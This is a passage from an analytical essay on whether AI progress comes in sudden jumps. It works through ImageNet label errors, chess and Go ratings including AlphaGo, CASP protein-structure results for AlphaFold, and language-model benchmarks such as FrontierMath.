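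The datasets had also grown. PASCAL VOC, the main image recognition contest before ImageNet, had 20 classes and 19,737 photographs in 2010. ImageNet started with 1,000 classes and almost 1.5 million photographs. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and a network of that size can easily memorise a small collection instead of learning what the objects look like. The large collection reduced this risk, as did dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one part.

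All of this was public before the 2012 contest. But the traffic sign contest had only 43 classes, and its pictures were cropped closely around the sign, so success there did not prove that networks could sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. The 2010 and 2011 ImageNet winners had also both used hand-designed features. A well-informed observer could reasonably have expected neural networks to overtake the older methods eventually, but the date and the size of the gain were much harder to predict.

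### Wrong labels

The organisers checked 1,500 test photographs and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the public validation set, which researchers use to test programs outside the contest. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

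Stricter standards probably account for much of the difference. Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators, had them study similar classes together and let them revise unclear definitions. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but a search traced it to a biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost identical, so a quick check would easily miss the mistake. The 12% is approximate because the annotators were not wildlife experts. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed for only 86% of photographs on whether the original label was right.

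A program can be marked correct on a photograph whose label is wrong. The validation and test photographs came from the same pool. If 12% of the test labels were also wrong, the 2017 winner must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least four-fifths of the mislabeled photographs, because it missed only 2.25% of all photographs. This could happen because five guesses can cover both of two similar kinds of snake, and a network trained on labels from the same process may learn the same mistakes.

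The error floor for the contest is therefore far below 12%, but its exact level affects how large the gains of the last few years appear. If the floor was 2%, AlexNet's lead would grow only from 4.1 to 4.2 years. But avoidable errors would have fallen from 0.99% to 0.25% in 2017, a drop of 1.38 in log error. That would make the 2017 step the largest instead of one of the smallest. Because the test labels are still secret, outsiders cannot check whether progress slowed after 2015.

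Klare suggested checking whether the best face recognition programs all fail on the same items. This kind of check is easier to carry out on the validation set. Guo found 1,892 photographs that 66 networks all got wrong on their first guess. Where annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% of the photographs had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single labelled object. Most of the shared failures were therefore due to problems with the test.

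### The rebuilt test set

Researchers had used the same validation photographs for years and might have unintentionally adapted their programs to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every program's first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, a loss the researchers equated to about five years of progress.

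The programs scored lower on the new photographs but kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old photographs corresponded to more than one on the new ones. If the later programs had owed their scores to tuning, they would have lost more than the earlier ones, but they lost less. The yearly gains therefore reflect real improvement, even though the scores overstate how well the programs handle new photographs. The size of the loss also shows that changing the test can badly distort a record, even when the testers try to keep everything the same.

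Rebuilding the test did not fix the labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new photographs have wrong ones.

### ImageNet today

The organisers held the last contest in 2017 and marked its end with a workshop, *Beyond ILSVRC*. Researchers still use the validation set, and first-guess accuracy on the original labels remains the most commonly reported score in image recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues. Researchers have kept reporting it despite clear warnings. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found that the newest programs of the time already matched the paper's corrected labels better than the original labels did.

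The original labels now favour some programs over others. Volkov and colleagues tested several programs after leaving out the photographs with no valid class. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet labels, scored 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the corrected ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model with no special training for the task, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The original labels exaggerate the gap between the two models by about five percentage points, probably because EVA-02 has learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

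EVA-02 also does much better where the label is not in doubt. On photographs with a single labelled class and an original label that the annotators confirmed, its accuracy was 96.9%. That 3.1% error rate is about a third of its 8.7% error rate on the original labels overall, so the standard score largely obscures how far a very good program is from perfect.

Some researchers have tried to leave room for further progress by building benchmarks only from photographs that existing programs get wrong, but this also raises the proportion of bad labels. ImageNet-Hard, for example, draws partly on the original validation set, and Guo reports that for 32% of those photographs, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. Even a program that identified every object perfectly would fail on these, and its developers could easily mistake the resulting plateau for a limit on what machines can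 recognise.

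## Chess and Go

Chess and Go programs play against each other or against people, so their scores do not depend on an answer key. This avoids a problem in ImageNet, where wrong labels limited how far the measured error rate could fall. Testers in Sweden have rated chess programs every year since 1984, so the chess record also has few gaps.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system turns game results into ratings. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. A player's expected score, the average number of points per game, depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

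expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each expect 50%. A player who is 100 points ahead expects 64%, one who is 400 ahead expects 91%, and one who is 800 ahead expects 99%. The formula also works in reverse, so a match score gives an estimate of the rating gap:

d = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

The Elo scale expresses the log odds of winning in different units, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its log odds of beating any fixed opponent therefore rise linearly too.

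Unlike an error rate, which cannot fall below zero, the Elo scale has no limit, so the next program can always be 100 points better than the last. But ratings are meaningful only within one group of players. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the chess program Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another. The two lists alter the starting position in different ways. Pohl, who runs another list, calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks programs this strong have no realistic human rating.

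### Forty years of chess ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tests programs on standard computers at tournament speed. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) put Leela Chess Zero first with 3,586 points. A reply to Sandin's post gives 1,631 for the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer from 1984. The difference averages about 50 points a year over 39 years.

The true rate may be a little higher. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*, the association lowered the whole list several times, by about 280 points in total, to match human ratings. If the 1984 figure predates all these corrections, programs gained about 57 points a year.

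AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on a straight-line trend. With a trend of 50 points a year, such a jump would require a gain of about 550 points in one year, enough for the new program to score 96% against the old leader. The top ten programs on the 2023 list were within 30 points of one another, which gives no sign of such a jump since then.

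The largest jump AI Impacts found was in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on the Swedish list four years ahead of the trend. The testers began using faster computers at the same time, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. The jump was larger on the Swedish list than on lists that kept their old computers, by roughly the same amount. Without those 120 points, Deep Rybka 3 would have been about two years ahead of the trend.

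Faster computers have a smaller effect on some programs. The 2023 list includes five programs that Sandin's group tested on both an older and a newer machine. Their ratings were 28 to 79 points higher on the newer one. Most of these ratings have a margin of error of about 35 points, so the individual differences are uncertain.

The Swedish record doesn't include the most famous event in computer chess, Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue ran on special-purpose hardware, while the association tested programs that people could run on ordinary machines. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, as the Internet Chess Club (2025) recounts. IBM upgraded it heavily, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

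These scores imply that Deep Blue was 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 above him in 1997, but a six-game match is too short for a reliable estimate. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won in 1997, Kasparov would have won the match by the same margin. If the estimates were right, Deep Blue gained about 180 points in 15 months, a little over two years sooner than it would have at the usual pace.

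### Neural networks in chess

Until 2017 the strongest chess programs searched millions of positions and judged each one with rules that experts had written and refined over decades. AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero started from random moves, knowing only the rules of the game, and became superhuman within 24 hours.

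In its first published match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, which equals only two years of progress on the chess record. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that critics objected to the playing conditions and that AlphaZero may have had better hardware. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised chips, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with little memory.

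A longer match produced a smaller gap. Pete reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. "Crushes" fits the wins and losses, but counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 57%, a lead of only 52 Elo points. According to Stockfish's developers, by January 2020 Stockfish 11, which still used hand-written rules, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten.

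Stockfish adopted a small neural network in August 2020. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because most of its calculations carry over from one move to the next. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new version scored 63% against the old one in a test of 60,000 fast games, a gain of 93 Elo points. Stockfish 12 followed a month later. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that it was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken 2.6 years. It took under eight months, so Stockfish reached that strength about two years early.

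On the Swedish list the same change is worth only 18 points, which is within the margin of error. Draws are the likely reason. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a strong enough opponent can hold even a perfect player to a score close to 50%. This may limit how high chess ratings can go, even though the rating formula sets no maximum.

Results between old and new versions of Stockfish support this explanation. The developers' tests put Stockfish 12 about 280 points above Stockfish 8, which means it should score 83% against the older version. But Stockfish 16, which is newer still, scored only 70% against Stockfish 8 in 40 games for the Swedish list. Many developers test from lopsided opening positions, which produce fewer draws and larger rating gaps. In 2026, Stockfish's developers still reported a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, but a list with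 many draws could show almost none of it.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a large board and try to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones, called a handicap, and one stone is worth about one amateur rank. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1-kyu, then up through the dan grades from 1-dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

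At the end of 1997 the leading Go program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals with a handicap of 11 extra stones and won two of the three games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts this to about 6-kyu, the level of a moderate amateur. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs. Chess programs could use extra speed to look further ahead, but nobody had found a good way for Go programs to judge the positions they reached.

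Monte Carlo tree search got around this problem in 2006. A program using it plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and records who wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well. Because many processors can share this work, more hardware again made programs stronger.

In August 2008 a program called MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. In March 2012 another program, Zen, beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the top grade (9-dan), with only four stones. Computer-go.info's conversion put Zen between 5-dan and 6-dan. Programs had gained about ten stones in 14 years, or 0.7 a year. Katja Grace estimated in 2013 that they had gained about one stone a year over three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for around half of the gain.

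These rates are rough. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes the Go programmer David Fotland's warning that the early data are poor. Progress also seems to have slowed after 2012, since the program Crazy Stone still had a four-stone handicap when it beat another 9-dan professional in March 2014.

### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

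In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap. AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network to Monte Carlo tree search, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind's researchers said people had thought such a feat was at least a decade away. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes AlphaGo's rise as "coming out of nowhere" and contrasts it with the decade or more that IBM's team spent on Deep Blue.

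That contrast is between two projects, and the two fields as a whole look more alike. Programs took about 40 years to beat the best chess player, counting from the first complete chess program in about 1957, and 49 years to beat the best Go player, counting from the first Go program in 1968.

The trend also implied a shorter wait than the expected decade. In March 2014 the best programs were about three and a half stones weaker than a top professional. At one stone a year they would have closed the gap in late 2017, and at half a stone a year in 2021. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, between one and a half and five years earlier than these rates implied.

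The gain looks larger when measured in ratings. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, which implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. A score this one-sided gives only a rough estimate, since one more loss would have reduced the lead to about 960.

The main objection is that AlphaGo used far more hardware than its rivals. It played Fan Hui with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, whereas programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. In *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin (2017) discusses a graph by the policy researcher Miles Brundage of how AlphaGo's rating rose with its hardware. Each time the hardware was multiplied by the same factor, the rating rose by a roughly constant number of points, or fewer. A company willing to spend enough can therefore achieve a result several years before it would be possible on cheaper hardware.

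DeepMind's 2016 paper lists ratings for AlphaGo, based on fast test games on several sets of hardware, and a rating of 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best commercial program. It equates one amateur rank with roughly 230 points. The table uses two baseline rates of progress, one stone a year and half a stone a year. The slower rate allows for the weak progress after 2012.

| AlphaGo's hardware | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years, at one stone a year | Years, at half a stone a year |
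|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors, 1 graphics processor | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 48 processors, 8 graphics processors | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,202 processors, 176 graphics processors | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

AlphaGo passes the ten-year cut-off only with its full hardware and against the slower baseline. On one large machine it falls short, and with a single graphics processor it is barely ahead of the trend.

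Using the smallest configuration probably overcorrects for hardware. AlphaGo was designed to rely on graphics processors, and going from one to two added 557 points, so one seems to have been too few. Its networks could also play at the level of strong tree search programs without looking ahead, which extra hardware during play cannot explain. The version with eight graphics processors is a fairer comparison, and it came four to eight years early.

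Later versions weaken the hardware objection further, because they played better on fewer chips. A TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks.

| Version | Date | Result | Rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | from December 2016 | won 60 online games; beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
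| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | beat Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, whereas the first version of AlphaGo had trained on human games. But its training took an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, mainly because researchers used more chips at once and paid for them. Older Go programs needed little or no training of this kind, so there is no obvious way to compare them fairly with AlphaGo Zero.

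None of the later versions was a jump on its own. Measured against a trend of half a stone a year, AlphaGo Master was the furthest ahead, arriving about nine years early. Against a trend of one stone a year, it was about four years early. But together the versions gained 3,256 points on Crazy Stone in about two years, which is 14 years of progress even at one stone a year. Someone who tested Go programs in the autumn of 2015, just before AlphaGo, and again two years later would have recorded a jump of 12 years. These ratings rest largely on games between related programs, which can exaggerate the gaps. The evidence favours a very sharp change of pace, in several large steps, over a single jump.

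### Crossing the level of a champion

A steady rise in rating can produce an abrupt change in who wins. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year, the long-run pace in chess, and plays a human champion whose strength never changes. It starts 400 points below the champion and is 400 points above 16 years later. The last column gives its chance of winning a 100-game match outright, assuming no draws.

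| Years before or after drawing level | Rating gap | Expected score | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | −400 | 9% | almost 0% |
| 4 before | −200 | 24% | almost 0% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1 before | −50 | 43% | 6% |
| Level | 0 | 50% | 46% |
| 1 after | +50 | 57% | 91% |
| 2 after | +100 | 64% | 99.7% |
| 4 after | +200 | 76% | almost 100% |
| 8 after | +400 | 91% | almost 100% |

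The program's expected score is 10% when it is rated 382 points below the champion and 90% when it is rated 382 points above. At 50 points a year, moving between the two takes 763 / 50, or 15.3 years, but the match result turns around in about two. Someone who followed only the matches would see the program go almost at once from always losing to always winning, though counting individual games would have given them years of warning.

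Go programs crossed this range much faster. A program that gains one stone a year, or 230 rating points, takes 3.3 years to go from 10% to 90%. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 1,400 points a year between October 2015 and the end of 2016, and at that pace the same climb takes just over six months. The Go world learned of Fan Hui's defeat only in January 2016, so it had less than two months to prepare for the match with Lee Sedol.

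## Protein structure prediction

In 2018 DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, entered a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment takes far more work.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has been held every two years since 1994. Its organisers post the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predicted shapes, and they cannot tune their programs to the test proteins because they don't have the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with experiment without knowing who made them (Kryshtafovych,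 Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIII*).

### The score and the record

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If those percentages are 30, 50, 80 and 100, the prediction scores 65.

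A random prediction typically scores 20 to 30. At scores above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the details are too. The score gives partial credit, so it can rise long before the predictions are accurate enough to use.

The hardest targets have no detectable relatives among proteins of known shape, so a program has no template to copy. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in 2018, charted the best group's average score on these targets in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). That score was almost flat for about ten years before 2012.

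| Round | Best group's average | Best prediction for each target, from any group |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 20 | – |
| 2014 | about 22 | – |
| 2016 | about 40 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | about 58 (AlphaFold) | 65.7 |
| 2020 | 84.6 (AlphaFold 2) | about 85 |

In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, automatic-ally (2018) read the 2016 and 2018 values off AlQuraishi's chart. The 2012 and 2014 values are rougher estimates based on AlQuraishi's remarks that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per round since 2012 and about the same size as the gain from 2014 to 2016. They are probably too low, since they are no better than random. One reason is that the group the assessors ranked first in 2012 did not have the highest average GDT_TS.

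The 84.6 figure comes from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) and covers 38 targets, 15 of which were borderline cases with very distant relatives. Including these cases raised AlphaFold 2's score little, if at all. DeepMind reported a median of 87.0 on the hardest class alone, according to jmersh's *AlphaFold at CASP14*.

After 2020 the organisers considered the division by difficulty "no longer very relevant". Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best predictions for single proteins had a median score above 90 in every round from 2020 to 2024, with almost no improvement in 2024.

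### How early the results came

AlphaFold's 2018 score was 18 points above the best group's in 2016. At the average pace since 2012, 5 points a year, that gain would have taken 3.6 years. It took two, so the result came 1.6 years early. The table repeats the calculation for both results with different baselines. For log error, the error is the distance from 100. The baselines that start in 2002 assume no progress before 2012.

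| Result | Baseline | Years early, points | Years early, log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2014–2016 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2012–2016 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2002–2016 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2014–2018 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2012–2018 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2002–2018 | 9.2 | 22.9 |

AlphaFold's 2018 result is a jump only if the baseline includes the flat decade, since it matched the pace of progress in the two years just before it. AlQuraishi notes that academic groups made an equally large advance in 2016, which received little press coverage.

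Whether AlphaFold 2 was a sudden jump is much less clear. Almost any improvement would count as a jump when compared with the flat decade alone, but the pace had plainly changed by 2018, and a forecaster would have had little reason to average the new pace with the old one. The baselines from 2012 or later are fairer, and AlphaFold 2 was less than ten years ahead of each of them.

The 7.3-year figure is fragile, though. It rises to 9.8 years if the best group's score in 2012 was 30 instead of 20. It also depends on what counts as a perfect score, because the measured shapes contain errors too. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIV* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) says that earlier rounds had suggested a practical limit of about 90. If the error is measured from 90 instead of 100, AlphaFold 2 came 11.6 years early, which makes it a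 jump. That limit was too low for easy targets, where the best predictions averaged about 95, but it may be about right for hard ones, whose measured shapes tend to be less precise. So we can't tell from the available scores whether AlphaFold 2 was a jump on log error. In points, it falls short of a jump on every baseline, though only narrowly if the years of stagnation are counted.

### Harder targets and the two-year gap

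Easier proteins cannot explain the gains. The average difficulty of the hardest targets barely changed from 2014 to 2018, and the organisers rated the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

On the same 38 difficult targets, AlphaFold 2 also scored about 18 points higher than the best first-choice predictions from all the other groups combined, which averaged 66.5. The best predictions without DeepMind had risen to that level from 52.9 in 2016, a gain of 3.4 points a year. At that pace, the other groups would have needed about five more years to match AlphaFold 2, or nine if progress is measured in log error. These estimates are rough because the two averages cover slightly different classes of target and prediction.

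The first AlphaFold had held its lead for a much shorter time. By 2020 other groups had passed its accuracy, and even fully automatic prediction servers were about as good as the best entries of 2018.

A two-year gap between tests can make steady progress look like a jump, but only a limited one. For a result to come ten years early after a two-year gap, it must represent twelve years of progress, or six times the baseline rate. Measured in points, AlphaFold 2 improved at about twice the 2012–2018 rate. If DeepMind had improved steadily and CASP had run a test in 2019, the score that year would have been about 71, roughly a year ahead of the earlier trend.

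The schedule affects the research as well as the record. AlQuraishi complained that groups kept their discoveries secret until each round's results were out, so they shared their best ideas only every two years. Some of the progress in each round might therefore have come earlier if the groups had combined their methods.

### What other groups had already shown

Both versions of AlphaFold relied on a method that academic groups had developed. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other. A program can line up the sequences of many related proteins, look for positions that vary together, and infer which parts of the chain touch.

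For years, contact prediction worked badly, and only about 20% of the most confident predictions were right. One difficulty was that if residue A touches residue B and B touches residue C, A and C also tend to vary together, even when they are far apart. Newer statistical methods reduced this problem by considering all pairs at once. According to CASP's summary of progress, the best group's success rate rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, when 26 methods beat the best one of 2014.

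Several groups then reached about 70% in 2018, using deep networks that treat a table of contacts as an image. The gains of 2016 and 2018 were almost equal in log odds, at 0.87 and 0.97. Anyone following contact prediction would have seen progress speed up two years before DeepMind arrived.

AlphaFold's network predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was, not just whether they touched. DeepMind's program then adjusted the chain to fit those distances as closely as possible. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had independently published a similar use of distances a few weeks before the results. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, used only contacts but had a more sophisticated program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold.

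### The new design and the new team

The published methods explain much less of the 2020 result. Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before passing them to the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 gave the network the sequences themselves. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi used DeepMind's brief talk to infer how the system worked.

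The network weighted the sequences, estimated the distances, and used those estimates to revise the weights, over many rounds. It then turned the result into a three-dimensional shape and refined the atoms' positions directly. DeepMind trained all these stages together, so training could use errors in the final shape to correct every earlier stage. This also helps with a common fault of separate distance predictions, which can contradict one another so that no real shape fits them all.

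Parts of this had precedents. AlQuraishi had built a single system trained to predict shape from sequence, although it did not do well in 2018. But DeepMind was the first to make the combination work. The contact predictions submitted in 2020 were no better than those of 2018, which suggests that the older approach was producing smaller gains.

DeepMind also brought people and equipment that the field had lacked. Dozens of academic groups worked on the problem, with perhaps a few hundred people in total, many of them students and researchers on short contracts. AlQuraishi argued that these groups had few professional software engineers, and that drug companies had invested almost nothing in the basic problem. DeepMind's team had about ten members in 2018, but they worked full time on a shared goal and could quickly test and discard designs. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for several weeks on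 128 of Google's specialised chips.

A large, well-funded team can break a trend in a small field because the trend reflects what the field could do with its old resources. Before 2018, CASP scores measured the pace of academic groups working mostly separately, so they could not show how fast a company would progress if it spent heavily on the problem.

Money and organisation do not fully explain DeepMind's lead. It already had both in 2018, when its lead equalled about one round of normal progress. Its much larger lead in 2020 came after it replaced AlphaFold's original design. The evidence does not cleanly separate the causes, because the team had also grown and gained two years of experience, and a poorer group might never have found the new design. AlQuraishi estimated that half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from simple new ideas and half from engineering.

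### Whether participants saw it coming

After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi extrapolated from the trend in scores, including AlphaFold's result, and suggested that the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in four years. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached 84.6 in two years, so by this measure it was two years ahead of his published projection.

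AlQuraishi rejected the suggestion that he had foreseen AlphaFold 2's accuracy. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and the next-best group was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms, which he had not expected until the end of the decade. A rough fold and a nearly exact one can both get a respectable GDT_TS, so the score understates how surprising the result was to people who cared about fine detail. AlQuraishi thought the popular comparison with AlexNet was too weak, and called the result "more akin to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012".

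Others were surprised too. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) describes a field used to "baby steps" that had little reason to expect anything different in 2020. The organisers had also misjudged what great accuracy would require. In 2008 they added a separate test for refining rough predictions because they assumed that getting every atom right would take detailed simulation of the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 did not use such simulation, yet it was far more accurate than any refined prediction.

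DeepMind's entry in 2018 was a warning, since it showed that a capable new team was working on the problem. But AlQuraishi wrote at the time that DeepMind could enter the field only once, and that the boost from its engineering might not recur.

### What stayed hard

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single proteins and needed the sequences of related proteins to do so. Most proteins work in combination with others, and CASP results in 2020 showed little progress in predicting these complexes. Participants expected this to change quickly. AlQuraishi predicted that extending the method to complexes would be easier than the original advance, and the organisers said complexes were likely to be the next problem solved.

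In 2022 the accuracy of predicted contacts between proteins almost doubled. Most of the successful entries built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022). Earlier progress on protein complexes had been slow, so this gain may well count as a jump under the ten-year rule, although experts had said they expected a large improvement.

Predictions of protein complexes still fall short of experimental accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, probably because the two partners did not evolve together and their sequences hold few clues about where they touch. In 2024 the most successful group on these antibody complexes did badly on three of the eight test cases. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in Xinhua's *Chinese Research Team Wins Several Firsts in International Protein Structure Prediction Contest* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National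 Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first on complexes, including immune complexes, in the 2026 round. The ranking only compares teams with each other, so it does not show how close the predictions came to the measured shapes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best candidate.

Progress has been much slower on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that, like proteins, folds into complicated shapes. In 2024, nearly all predictions were poor for RNAs that had no similar RNA with a known shape. Deep learning programs did no better than traditional ones, and the best scores were no higher than in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that researchers have measured far fewer RNA shapes than protein shapes, so the networks have too little to learn from.

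Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work, and programs usually predict the alternative shapes poorly unless a similar example is available. A correct final shape also doesn't show how the chain folds into it. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that the problem of how chains fold might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve, and that nobody yet knew which.

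## Language models

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are more general than AlphaFold, which DeepMind built for one task. Developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers can therefore test the same model on mathematics, science, programming and much else. Few of these tests produce a long record, because models often go from very low scores to nearly full marks within two years.

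GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is typical. In late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models passed the specialists within about a year, and that OpenAI's o3 reached 88%. It also finds that where models overtake experts, they usually climb from well below expert level in one to two years.

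Some gains of this kind are smaller than they look. On SWE-bench, a programming test, models located the faulty file from a bug report far more often in the projects used by the test than in other projects, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the test's projects. Other benchmarks have an error floor because some of their questions are faulty. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

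### FrontierMath in log odds

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch had then declared the tier saturated. Epoch's own data include some of the record scores between these two results.

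| Date | Model | Best score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | – | about 5% | 2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | −3.7 |

The raw score rose 26 points in the first six months and 67 in the next eight. In log odds, the speedup is smaller, from 4.3 a year to 6.8. Part of the speedup may come from the revision, if Epoch repaired or removed problems that no model could have solved. The last score, 97.6%, also corresponds to only one failure in 41 or 42 problems, and a second failure would have lowered the later rate to about 5.7.

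Either way, models improved on this test roughly ten times as fast as face verification programs did after 2002, which improved by about 0.55 a year. At the pace of the first six months, going from 5% to only one failure would take about a year and a half. Therefore, no score on Tier 4 could come ten years early, however abruptly the models improved. Someone who tested once a year would still have been surprised to see 5% in July 2025 and probably around 90% a year later.

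### Emergent abilities

Early arguments about jumps in language models compared models by size rather than by date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), when scores rose sharply.

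Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability often result from how a test is scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using all-or-nothing scoring.

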